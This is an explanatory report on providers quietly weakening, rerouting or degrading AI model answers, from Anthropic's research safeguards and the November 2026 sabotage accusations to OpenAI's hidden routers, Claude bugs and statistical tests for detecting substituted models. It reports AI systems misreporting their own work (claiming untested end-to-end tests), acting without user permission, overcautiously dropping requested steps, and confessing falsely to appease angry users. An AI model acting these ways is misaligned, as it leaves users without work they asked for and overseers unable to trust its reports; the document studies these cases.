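The section shows that Anthropic planned the safeguard carefully. Before launching it, the company built prototypes, saw them fail, measured the side effects and interviewed its models. The section also shows that weakening a model on one subject can have unintended effects. Some prototypes caused reasoning failures in addition to withholding facts, and a user who met those failures would probably have taken them for a fault.

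### Limits built into Fable 5.2

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again as one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertised improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. It also announced that Anthropic had deliberately improved the model less at some kinds of AI research.

According to passages quoted in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026), Anthropic took steps during training to limit advances in the research skills that could most directly speed up AI development. These skills include improving the architecture of large language models and optimizing kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations on a chip. In these areas, both versions "perform at about the level of Opus 5.5", a less capable Claude model.

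These limits differ from the June safeguard. They are in the weights, so they affect every customer equally, including the vetted organizations that use Mythos 5.2, and nothing has to read a request and decide whether to weaken the answer. Anthropic also announced them in the model's launch post, whereas Willison described the June policy as "tucked away" in a system card of more than 300 pages. Customers who read the launch post can choose another model for kernel work, but those who don't won't learn about the limits from the model's answers.

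Anthropic also wrote that it had made sure the changes did not affect related skills, such as agentic coding (in which the model carries out programming tasks largely on its own), hardware development and traditional machine-learning research. It said it does not change these skills while the model is answering users' requests either. For a small set of topics, such as kernels for certain unusual chips, requests to the 5.2 models go to Claude Opus 5 instead, and Anthropic describes these fallbacks as transparent.

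| Arrangement | How the answer becomes weaker | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch, frontier AI work | Anthropic alters Fable 5 while it answers a flagged request | Nothing in the answer; the rule is in the system card |
| Fable 5 after the reversal, frontier AI work | In the app, Opus 4.8 answers the flagged request | A notice naming the model |
| Fable 5.2, certain AI-research skills | Anthropic limits the skills during training, for everyone | Nothing in the answer; the limits are in the launch post |
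| Fable 5.2, a small set of topics | Opus 5 answers | A fallback that Anthropic describes as transparent |

The boundary between limited and unaffected skills is hard to draw. A hobbyist who adjusts the design of a small language model could be doing traditional machine-learning research or improving a language-model architecture. If Fable 5.2 does this badly, the cause might be the announced limits, an unintended side effect of them or an ordinary mistake. Anthropic's statement that it protected related skills is evidence that it tried to prevent side effects, but outsiders would need their own tests to find out how well it succeeded.

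Howard's complaint that the restrictions run in one direction also gained force. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation organization METR, published a few days before the release, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that the new model did not cross the company's risk threshold for automated research. A company getting this much help from AI has a good reason to worry about AI's effect on the pace of development, but also a commercial reason not to share that help with competitors.

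### The accusations of November 2026

About two weeks after the release, users began to claim that Claude was deliberately ruining machine-learning projects. *Claude als Saboteur?* (Cornelißen, 2026) traces the claims to a post on X on November 24, which more users took up on November 27. A discussion on the technology forum Hacker News received over 600 points. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) describes complaints about a range of uses, not only AI research.

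One of the more specific accusations came from the developer Astropulse, who claimed to have been skeptical at first. Astropulse showed a model whose training Claude had supervised for 24,000 steps next to one that Google's Gemini Neon had trained for 4,000. The comparison implied that Gemini had achieved more in a sixth of the steps. Astropulse also used Gemini to examine other projects Claude had worked on, and reported that it found "active decisions" to slow down the developer's tools.

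If the comparison was fair, it shows that Claude did worse on this project, but not why. One training step can process eight examples or eight hundred, so step counts aren't a standard measure, and one badly chosen setting can spoil a long run. The result could also be chance. If 1,000 users compared Claude with an equally good assistant, and Claude did strikingly worse by luck one time in ten, about 100 users would have an alarming result to post, while the other 900 would have little reason to write anything.

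Gemini's inspection has a different weakness. Most large programs contain choices that make them slower, such as extra checks or simple methods that are easier to maintain. A model asked to look for sabotage may describe these as deliberate sabotage. For a useful inspection, Astropulse would need to give Gemini code from several assistants, without telling it which assistant wrote what, and see whether it found more "active decisions" in Claude's.

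Breunig, writing on November 27, had seen only screenshots and secondhand accounts, not full records or repeatable experiments. Breunig also mentions a benchmark of AI development on which Fable 5.2 scores below GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. But the limits Anthropic had announced would be expected to lower scores in this area, so the result isn't evidence of a second, secret measure.

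Anthropic replied through an employee, Edwin Arbus, who posted on X overnight before November 28. Cornelißen notes that the company had not yet issued a formal statement, though Arbus wrote as "we". Arbus said that Anthropic had not trained Claude to sabotage work, and that errors in Claude's code are not sabotage just because another AI agent can find them. He also acknowledged the hidden safeguard of June and said it had been in use for the first two days after Fable 5's launch. *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed some of the recent complaints to overcaution in the model.

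An overcautious model avoids harmless steps that it treats as risky. If a user asks for a training script that copies data from a website, the model might leave out the copying because of copyright and substitute a small sample. If the user doesn't notice, the trained model will be poor and the script will look sabotaged. Overcaution could explain the reports from outside machine learning, which Breunig says concerned choices about privacy, copyright and other regulation, because a cautious model would be likely to hold back there. It is a less natural explanation for a badly chosen training setting.

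*Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) cites the Fable 5.2 system card, which reports that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. This high rate supports the view that the model can fail badly at research without anyone intervening while it runs. But the percentage alone doesn't show whether the model quit out of caution, because of the training limits or because the tasks were too hard. Users would also notice a missing experiment, whereas the accusations were mostly about work that looked finished but turned out to be bad.

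Other parts of Anthropic's system cards describe mistakes of that subtler kind. Mowshowitz quotes the 5.2 card on a biology exercise in which Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research that was only superficially relevant. Yet in the same set of exercises, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model. The June card lists failures of Mythos 5 in Anthropic's own work. In one case it claimed to have tested something from end to end when it had not, and in another it reported a software release as healthy without checking enough. Anthropic had no reason to sabotage itself, so these cases show that a model can mislead its users without any hidden policy.

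### When initiative looks like sabotage

Breunig's own explanation is that developers now build models to take initiative because users complain when a model keeps asking questions. The model therefore makes many decisions by itself and produces more work than anyone can review. Users who disagree with those decisions may see them as incompetence or sabotage.

Breunig had run into this while using Claude for unusual experiments. After an offhand remark or a note for later, Claude would change many variables in the next run without mentioning it, and Breunig had to find the changes and repeat the work. Written instructions to base hypotheses on observations and change only one variable at a time largely solved the problem. Breunig had similar trouble with GPT and GLM models, and even with models that had their safeguards removed. This is one programmer's experience, but it counts against the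 idea that the problem was specific to Anthropic.

According to the June system card, Anthropic examined 40,000 sessions of Mythos 5 in Claude Code and found a negative tone in about 1.4%. The most common cause, in 34.7% of those sessions, was that the assistant had acted without the user's permission. That is about one in 200 of all sessions. The figure is for an earlier model and excludes cases where nobody noticed or complained. But at that rate, a tool with a million sessions a day would produce about 5,000 such incidents daily, more than enough to account for a week of angry screenshots.

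None of this proves that Anthropic did not alter the answers. Its own documents show that it adopted and withdrew a hidden safeguard in June and limited certain skills of Fable 5.2 in training. The claim that it secretly made Claude sabotage users' projects in November rests on anecdotes that have more ordinary explanations, and Anthropic denies it. The June case supports suspicion because it proves that Anthropic was able and willing to weaken answers without telling the users who received them. It also gives reason for doubt, because Anthropic published that rule on the day it took effect. Hiding a similar rule in November would have meant breaking an explicit promise made less than three weeks earlier.

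Some news coverage made the accusations seem better supported than they were. On November 27, at the height of the dispute, EconoTimes reported that Anthropic "has added undisclosed interventions" to Fable 5 and that users are not told when these apply. The article cites the June 9 system card and presents its rule as current, although Anthropic had replaced that rule more than five months earlier. The rule also concerned the original Fable 5, whereas the new complaints followed the release of Fable 5.2.

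### Why a confession from Claude proves nothing

Users who suspect sabotage often ask Claude about it, and Claude sometimes confesses. Breunig argues that the confession isn't evidence, because a model will almost always apologize to an angry user, even for a good decision. Breunig suggests testing this by pretending to be angry after the model has done excellent work, and says the model will give in.

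A confession would be informative only if Claude gave one much more often when the accusation was true. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a provider weakened a particular piece of work, and that the model, when accused, confesses 90% of the time if the provider did so and 80% if it didn't. Out of 1,000 accusations, 50 would be correct and would produce 45 confessions, while the 950 false ones would produce 760. Only 45 of the 805 confessions, or 5.6%, would be true, which is barely higher than the original 5% chance.

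There is also little reason to think that Claude would have this information. A model can't normally detect a steering vector that the provider has added to its activations, or identify which classifier flagged a request, but it can repeat what people have written about it. Breunig quotes the 5.2 system card, in which Anthropic says that some of Mythos 5.2's interview answers repeated online text about its welfare policies almost verbatim. A model whose training data included news about the June safeguard could describe a similar measure convincingly even if none existed.

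Claude's denials are equally weak evidence, as are its other statements about itself. In the same card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 broadly endorsed its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, but warned in every response against trusting this endorsement because Anthropic had trained the model on the document. The June finding that Mythos 5 preferred the visible safeguard to the hidden one has the same weakness.

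Asking the model still has some use. Breunig describes it as a good way to find out which earlier instruction led to a strange decision, perhaps a remark hundreds of lines back that the user has forgotten. The user can then check whether the remark is there. A record of the files Claude changed and the commands it ran is better evidence, because it shows what Claude did to the project. It doesn't show whether anyone had weakened the model.

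## What other switches, cuts and faults have changed answers without notice?

Users who suspected sabotage in November 2026 had reasons for suspicion besides the Fable 5 safeguard. Since August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had each confirmed changes they had not fully explained beforehand. OpenAI had twice sent certain requests to another model without notifying users, and had briefly lowered a new model's reasoning effort. Anthropic had twice traced weeks of complaints to faults in its own software, and the second time also to its own deliberate choices.

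### Emotional conversations in ChatGPT

In September 2025, ChatGPT began switching models in the middle of emotional conversations. OpenAI had announced part of this plan on September 2. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2025) explained that a router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI's reason was that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. OpenAI didn't say in the post whether it would notify users.

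Some of the strongest reactions came from people who used GPT-4o, an older model that many users had grown attached to. Lex's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* describes an investigation, posted on X on September 27, that used telemetry (technical data about the exchanges) to trace the cause to a hidden switch. The switch was sending some prompts to gpt-5-chat-safety, a model OpenAI had not documented. According to the news site The Decoder, Lex's own tests found that harmless emotional or personal messages often went to this stricter model, as did questions about the chatbot's persona or awareness. There also seemed to be a second hidden model for prompts that might ask for something illegal.

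On September 28, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a "new safety routing system". He wrote that the system handled "sensitive and emotional topics" and switched models for one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked (reproduced in Willison, 2025). TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* adds that users could not turn the router off, and quotes one who called the model menu "basically UI theater".

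Like Fable 5's original safeguard, the rule was public in outline, but users could not see when it applied. The published version also sounded narrower than the real one. A message saying that the user's dog has died concerns an emotional topic, but few readers of the September 2 post would have expected it to count as acute distress.

Asking ChatGPT which model had replied was a poor substitute for a label. The router handled each message separately, so a user would have had to ask after every reply. The question was also a new message, which the router could send to a different model.

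It's debatable whether these users got worse answers. A reasoning model may handle a crisis better, and OpenAI presented the switch as an improvement. But people who had chosen GPT-4o for its tone lost that tone. Neither the announcement nor Turley's statement included the share of messages affected or an end date for the test.

### Suspected hacking in Codex

OpenAI's next switch sent users to a clearly weaker model. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex for its programming assistant, Codex. OpenAI considered this its most capable model for cybersecurity, which made it useful both for repairing software and for breaking into it. On February 5, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced that automated monitors would look for suspicious activity and that people doing security work "may be impacted by these mitigations". OpenAI invited them to verify their identity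 but didn't say in the announcement that they might be switched to a different model.

A week later, a programmer on OpenAI's Pro plan noticed that Codex had suddenly become much slower and had a "very different feeling". The programmer turned on detailed logging and posted the result to Hacker News as *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). The log listed the model as "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11". The programmer later reported that the switch had happened again, even after identity verification.

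A post in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* relays what appears to be OpenAI's explanation. The company planned to notify users in every version of Codex when it was rerouting them. Programs that called the model directly would get an error with the code "cyber_policy" instead. So programs had a visible signal, but the people using Codex, who had to judge whether the code was any good, still had none.

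By the end of April, Codex did show a notice. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, by the developer Vaughan (2026), describes how the system worked by then. The model refused clearly malicious requests, while a classifier monitored the rest of the conversation and sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2. If an account was flagged repeatedly, OpenAI could send all of its requests to GPT-5.2, including those unrelated to security, until the user resolved the flags or the restriction expired. One banner that Vaughan quotes warned of "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk" and slower responses, but didn't mention a different model.

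The account-level rule makes mistakes more harmful. Under Fable 5's visible fallback, a wrong flag affects one answer, and the next harmless question goes to the full model. In Codex, a few wrong flags could leave a programmer with a weaker model for days of ordinary work. Vaughan points to dozens of reports of wrong flags on the Codex project's GitHub page, including one from a user who was only tidying up an interface. Login code and tests of a program's own defenses were common triggers. The reports show that mistakes happened, but Vaughan doesn't have the number of requests the classifier handled correctly, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

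### A brief cut in GPT-5.6 Sol's effort

In July 2026, OpenAI changed how much computation a model used without replacing the model. The model was Sol, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) presents as the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models released that month. Demand was heavy, and subscribers complained about how fast they used up their allowances. On July 12, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's core products, announced changes that would make Sol "more efficient across the board", with the exact impact "to be quantified and shared" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The announcement also temporarily removed a five-hour usage limit for paying users.

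Sottiaux disclosed the cut in reasoning effort in a separate post, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is learning from Gemini's trouble with usage limits* (2026). He said the team was experimenting with different levels of effort, especially for tasks that several AI agents share, and had briefly lowered the effort in a test before restoring it. OpenAI also reduced the amount of text the model could take in at once from 372,000 tokens to 272,000.

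Android Authority doesn't report how far OpenAI lowered the effort, for how many users or for how long. The system card appeared on July 9 and the article on July 13, so any cut after the public launch lasted about four days at most. The incident is small, but it is a confirmed case of a provider lowering effort and telling users afterwards.

A company has a legitimate reason to keep such a test quiet while it runs, because users who know they are in the low-effort group may judge the same answers more harshly and spoil the comparison. But some of those users will be relying on the answers for real work, and a researcher who measured Sol that week might have published results for a setting that no longer exists. OpenAI could have avoided much of this harm by announcing that it was running tests and letting users opt out, without revealing who was in which group.

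The word "efficient" can also mean either running the same computation at lower cost or doing less reasoning. Suppose a typical answer takes 1,000 reasoning tokens and 500 visible ones. If engineers cut the cost of running the same computation by 10%, the provider can count 10% less against the user's allowance, and the answer stays the same. If they cut the reasoning to 850 tokens instead, the total falls from 1,500 to 1,350, also a 10% drop. The user's meter looks the same in both cases, but the second answer used less reasoning. Android Authority attributes a 10% gain in usage to optimizations of the first kind.

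### Three bugs at once

In 2025, Anthropic's Claude models began giving different answers without any decision by the company to change them. In August and early September, users reported that replies had become worse or inconsistent. Some found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of English text, and others found obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), published on September 17, traced the reports to three overlapping bugs.

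| Bug | Models and requests affected | When |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4: 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | From August 5, with the main fix on September 4 |
| A wrong setting made very unlikely tokens likely | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | August 25 to 28 for Opus, to September 2 for Sonnet |
| The software sometimes lost the most likely token | Haiku 3.5, and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Late August to September 4 for Haiku, September 12 for Opus 3 |

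The misrouting affected some users much more than others. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The routing was also "sticky", so a user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. At most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's cloud were misrouted, and less than 0.0004% of those through Google's. One programmer could therefore get bad answers all afternoon while a colleague using the same model through Amazon saw nothing wrong.

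The third bug occurred on TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, and shows how a small technical mismatch can make a good model write nonsense.

Before Claude picks a token, the software discards the least likely candidates. It keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold, usually 99% or 99.9%. Claude computed its probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the TPUs work most naturally with 32-bit ones. To save time, the compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits. Two steps could then identify different tokens as the most likely, and the software sometimes discarded the most likely token.

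In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that a token was occasionally missing and added a workaround. On August 26, 2025, its engineers rewrote this part of the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. But the workaround had also been hiding a second defect, in a fast method for finding the top candidates. The method saves time by accepting small errors among the least likely tokens, but for some batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results.

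In the earlier example, "Paris" had a probability of 97%. If the software loses "Paris", it must choose among candidates that share the remaining 3%, and the answer may go wrong from that word on, though the next request might be fine. Anthropic found that the bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. It eventually replaced the fast method with an exact one that was slightly less efficient.

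### Why Anthropic's tests missed the bugs

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests throughout this period, but none detected the decline. One reason it gave, quoted on Willison's blog, is that Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A model that writes one wrong word in a program may correct it before the test scores the result.

A bug that affects few answers is also hard to detect by testing. Suppose a model normally solves 80% of a set of 500 problems. If a bug ruins 0.8% of its answers, its expected score falls to 79.4%, but chance alone moves the score by about 1.8 points in either direction, so nobody would notice. A bug that ruined 16% of answers would lower the score to about 67%. That drop would be easy to see, but only if the test went through the same faulty routing as users' requests. Anthropic later promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that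 serve customers.

Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis too. Anthropic limits its engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't look at the bad answers. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped that day, but the company didn't immediately connect them to the change.

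Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), criticized an apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on single pieces of code. Such a test could check that the most likely token is always among the candidates, without needing a benchmark. The criticism is fair for the token-selection bug, although a simple check could still miss a bug that appears only at certain batch sizes. It applies less to the misrouting, where each server may have worked as designed but received the wrong traffic.

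On September 9, Anthropic wrote on its status page that a bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Eight days later, it published the 16% peak and the 30% figure for Claude Code users. The first description may be accurate as an average over the whole month, but it would have misled someone who had used Sonnet 4 on August 31.

Many users had reason to doubt Anthropic's denial that it lowers quality when demand is high. Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, acknowledged that the service had already had capacity problems for much of July and August, and rationing is a natural explanation for bad answers after such problems. Anthropic's detailed account makes rationing less likely, because the three bugs explain odd symptoms, such as Thai characters, that rationing would not produce.

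### Choices and a bug in Claude Code

Seven months later, on April 23, 2026, Anthropic attributed another wave of complaints to two deliberate changes, the lower default effort and the 100-word limit, and to a bug in how Claude Code handled the model's earlier reasoning. It had not changed the weights or the service it sells directly to programmers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the symptoms users described varied widely depending on when they used the tool and which features they used.

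Anthropic had lowered the default effort because Opus 4.6, at high effort, sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. The company knew from its own tests that medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence" and much shorter waits on most tasks, and it judged that most people would prefer the speed.

The bug began with a reasonable attempt to save users time and money. While Claude works on code, its reasoning stays in the conversation so that it can later see why it made each change. Anthropic also keeps a processed copy of the conversation, called a cache, which makes the next request cheaper but expires if the user stops working for a while. On March 26, Anthropic shipped a change for sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Because the cache had already expired, the change was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, resume with a shorter conversation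 and then keep all new reasoning as before.

But the program never switched the deletion off. After one long break, every later request kept only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of a task, even the reasoning behind that task disappeared.

For example, Claude might work out before the user's lunch break that it must leave a certain function alone because a payment system depends on it. When the user returned, that reasoning would be gone, and Claude might rewrite the function even though the code was still in the conversation. Users saw the tool repeat itself, forget its plans and make strange choices. The constant deletions also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some users' allowances ran out unusually fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10, after 15 days.

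This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and Anthropic's own employees, who use Claude Code every day. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, and there is little reason for an automated test to wait that long. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other, which changed how the program displayed reasoning, happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the version that customers had. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause after they began looking for it. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code along with the related code, and Opus 4.7 found the bug while Opus 4.6 did not.

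The dates explain why the reports were so confusing. The lower effort lasted from March 4 to April 7, the reasoning bug from March 26 to April 10, and the length limit from April 16 to 20. Between April 11 and 15, none of them affected anyone who had the latest version and the default settings. Yet on April 14, Fortune (2026) reported that users were angry. Some people had probably not updated, and others were still describing earlier weeks, but some complaints may have been unrelated to the three changes.

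In the Fortune article, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, mentioned the lower default and a February feature that lets the model decide how much to think. The full account came nine days later. The programming blog ice-ice-bear (2026) argues that the six weeks of muddled signals mattered more than any single cause.

Anthropic wrote in the April account that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is accurate if "models" means the weights, but Anthropic had openly chosen a setting that it knew made the answers customers pay for somewhat worse. The denial became harder to rely on less than seven weeks later, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 with its hidden safeguard.

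### What complaints can show

In 2023, many users complained that ChatGPT had become worse. The first well-known attempt to test such complaints was *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, of Stanford and Berkeley, put the same questions to the March and June versions of OpenAI's models. GPT-4's accuracy at deciding whether a number is prime fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

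Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that the study had measured a change in behavior, not a loss of ability. Every number in the test was prime, so a model that couldn't recognize primes would still score 100% if it always answered "prime" and zero if it always answered "not prime". When they tried numbers that aren't prime, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed the opposite. In the programming test, the June version put formatting marks around its code, and the study counted this as a failure without checking whether the code inside was correct.

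Chen and colleagues later added non-prime numbers and found a smaller drop in accuracy, from 84% to 51%. They partly attributed it to the June version being less likely to work step by step when asked. This is also a change in habit, because the model may still be able to do the steps it no longer shows. Such changes can still cause real damage. If a company's software expects plain code, it will break when the model starts adding formatting marks, even if the model has become better at programming. The study supported users' claims that ChatGPT had changed, but left open whether it had become less capable.

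Users can also perceive a decline when nothing has changed. If a model solves 80% of a programmer's problems and the programmer gives it ten a day, it will fail at least five of them on about one day in 30 by chance alone.

People also give a model harder work as they come to trust it. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of small tasks and 60% of large ones. If one in five of a user's tasks is large, it succeeds 84% of the time. If the share of large tasks rises to three in five, the same model succeeds 72% of the time. The user may remember that the model used to succeed more often but forget that the tasks were easier.

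Users' own instructions can also change the answers. Someone who adds "keep it brief" to their settings in March may have forgotten it by May, when the answers seem thin. A model may also seem worse as its novelty wears off. At first people notice what it can do that the old one couldn't, but after a few months they compare it with what they have come to expect. People who adopted a model after a few brilliant answers are especially likely to be disappointed, because those answers were partly luck.

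These explanations fit a gradual feeling of decline across many users and months, but not Thai characters in an English sentence or a jump in complaints on a single day. A complaint is better evidence if it includes a specific symptom, a date, and answers to the same request from before and after the suspected change. Anthropic said that users who sent feedback or posted "specific, reproducible examples" made it possible to find the problems of spring 2026.

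Users were right about both of OpenAI's switches, including the cause, because a single log they could inspect was enough to show the model's name. Users who complained about Claude in 2025 and Claude Code in 2026 were also right that quality had fallen. Willison wrote that the 2026 complaints were "grounded in real problems". But nothing in the replies these users received pointed to the cause, and Anthropic took weeks to find it. The common suspicion that Anthropic was rationing computation at busy times had no support in 2025. It has a little in 2026, because Anthropic also lowered the default effort, partly to make users' allowances last longer.

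This record doesn't mean most complaints are right. Providers publish detailed accounts when they find something, but rarely when they look and find nothing, so people remember the confirmed cases. The November 2026 accusations against Anthropic remain unconfirmed, as do many smaller ones.

The AI Downside's *'Gotten Lazy'* (2026) collected about two days of such complaints from Reddit in August 2026. It warned that the selection is not a survey and that annoyed people are more likely to post. Users of Perplexity, an AI search service, said its answers had become much shorter. A ChatGPT subscriber reported using up a five-hour Codex allowance in less than an hour. Users could check both complaints against their own records by comparing the word counts of old and new answers, or how much work an allowance covered before and after.

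Another user in the collection said that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was "nerfed", meaning weakened, through another company's software but "gold" when called directly from DeepSeek. The other company might have been running a cheaper copy, or its software might have added poor instructions or shortened the conversation. The user may also have received a few bad answers by chance. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing many answers to the same questions from both services.

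## Can tests on the outputs reveal a substituted model?

A user who suspects that a host is serving a weaker copy of a DeepSeek model can send the same prompts to the host and to DeepSeek, many times each, and compare the two sets of answers. If both run the same model with the same settings, answers from different sets should be about as similar as answers from the same set. This comparison, called a two-sample test, can expose a crude swap for a few cents. It works less well if the substitute is a close relative of the named model or handles only some of the requests.

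### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a two-sample test that needs only the text of the answers. It uses a simple measure of similarity, k, which counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If each word is one token, "the old red barn" and "the old red house" match in three positions, so k is 3. The test then computes a number called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

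MMD = E[k(r, r′)] + E[k(s, s′)] − 2 × E[k(r, s)]

Here r and r′ are two answers from the reference model, s and s′ are two from the endpoint, and E is the average over all pairs. If both sets of answers come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the MMD is close to zero.

Suppose the reference model answers a prompt twice, with "the old red barn" and "the old red house", and the endpoint answers it with "the big red barn" and "a big grey barn". The two reference answers have the same word in 3 positions, and the two endpoint answers match in 2. The four pairs of one reference answer and one endpoint answer match in 3, 1, 2 and 0 positions, an average of 1.5. The MMD is 3 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 2.

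To judge whether 2 is large, the auditor shuffles the answers between the sets and recalculates. Four answers can be split into two pairs in only three ways, and the other two splits both give −1. The real split has the highest value, but with an honest endpoint that would still happen about one time in three. This probability is called the p-value, and auditors usually want it below 5% before they flag an endpoint. With four answers it can't fall below one in three, so real audits use hundreds.

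Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each the start of a Wikipedia passage, and collected an average of 10 answers per prompt from each of the two models being compared. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against copies that were quantized or that added a watermark, a hidden pattern that lets a provider recognize its own text.

That figure comes from comparing tokens. Many endpoints return plain text, so the auditor has to compare individual characters, which is harder. With Llama-3.1 8B as the named model, the character test always detected a 4-bit copy and detected the larger 70-billion-weight version 75% of the time. It detected an 8-bit copy 7% of the time, barely more often than it would flag an endpoint running the named model.

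The team then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit. It flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of the original model run in both 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. Eleven of the 31 failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama-3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did.

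A failed test shows that the answers differ, but not that they are worse or that the host cheated. Sample answers suggested that Perplexity's output was less varied than the original's, which a lower temperature would also cause. On a programming test, the MMD between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores. Passing doesn't prove that the model is unchanged, either. Together AI passed every test although it had disclosed that it used quantization, either because the tested endpoints weren't quantized or because the test missed it. Liang co-founded Together AI, but the paper states that the team shared nothing with any tested provider before publication.

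### Ranking one answer per prompt

Asking a model the same question ten times is unusual, and a provider might notice. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) avoid the repetition by asking the endpoint each question only once. They took 100 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and had their own copy of the named model answer each one 100 times.

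The auditor uses the reference model to score how predictable each answer is. At each point in an answer, the model ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens, so unusual answers score higher. The auditor then finds the percentile of the endpoint's answer among the 100 reference answers. The percentile is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100% if the endpoint runs the reference model, but percentiles tend to cluster if it runs a different one.

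The Cramér–von Mises test measures this clustering. It sorts the n percentiles from lowest to highest, calls them r₁ to rₙ, and compares them with evenly spaced ones:

ω² = 1/(12n) + sum over i of ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

With four prompts, evenly spaced percentiles would be 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5%. An endpoint with percentiles of 10%, 40%, 60% and 90% gets a value of 0.02. One with 60%, 75%, 90% and 95%, whose answers all look unusual under the reference model, gets 0.47.

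Zhu and colleagues tested providers that sent anywhere from none to all of their requests to a substitute, and averaged each test's power over that range. Against 4-bit copies of three small models, the ranking test averaged 39% for Gemma, 64% for Llama and 59% for Mistral. Model Equality Testing, with the same number of requests, averaged 21%, 62.5% and 50%. Neither test detected 8-bit copies well, and the ranking test averaged 5% for Gemma and Mistral and 13% for Llama. The ranking test was much better at detecting hidden instructions that switched off a model's safety training, averaging above 85%.

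The ranking test is also less sensitive than Model Equality Testing to trivial differences in formatting. Hugging Face's service left out the space at the start of each answer from a Mistral model, which moved every character by one position. Model Equality Testing flagged the endpoint every time. When the researchers put the space back, the rate fell to 21%. However, the ranking test requires the auditor to run the named model, so it works only for models with published weights.

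### Why Cai and colleagues distrusted tests on text

Cai and colleagues evaluated the available detection methods against a provider that is trying to save money without getting caught. The simplest method is to ask the model what it is. Models usually named their family and developer, but fewer than 5% of answers about details such as size were correct. A hidden instruction to claim to be Llama usually disguised another model.

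Benchmarks did little better at detecting quantization. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit copy 77.8%. On a set of difficult science questions, the 8-bit copy scored higher than the original. The team also trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of several models, but the classifiers did no better than chance at telling original answers from quantized ones. Comparing answers word for word would flag every provider, because even at temperature 0, across 100 prompts, the answers from commercial endpoints never exactly matched those from the team's own copies.

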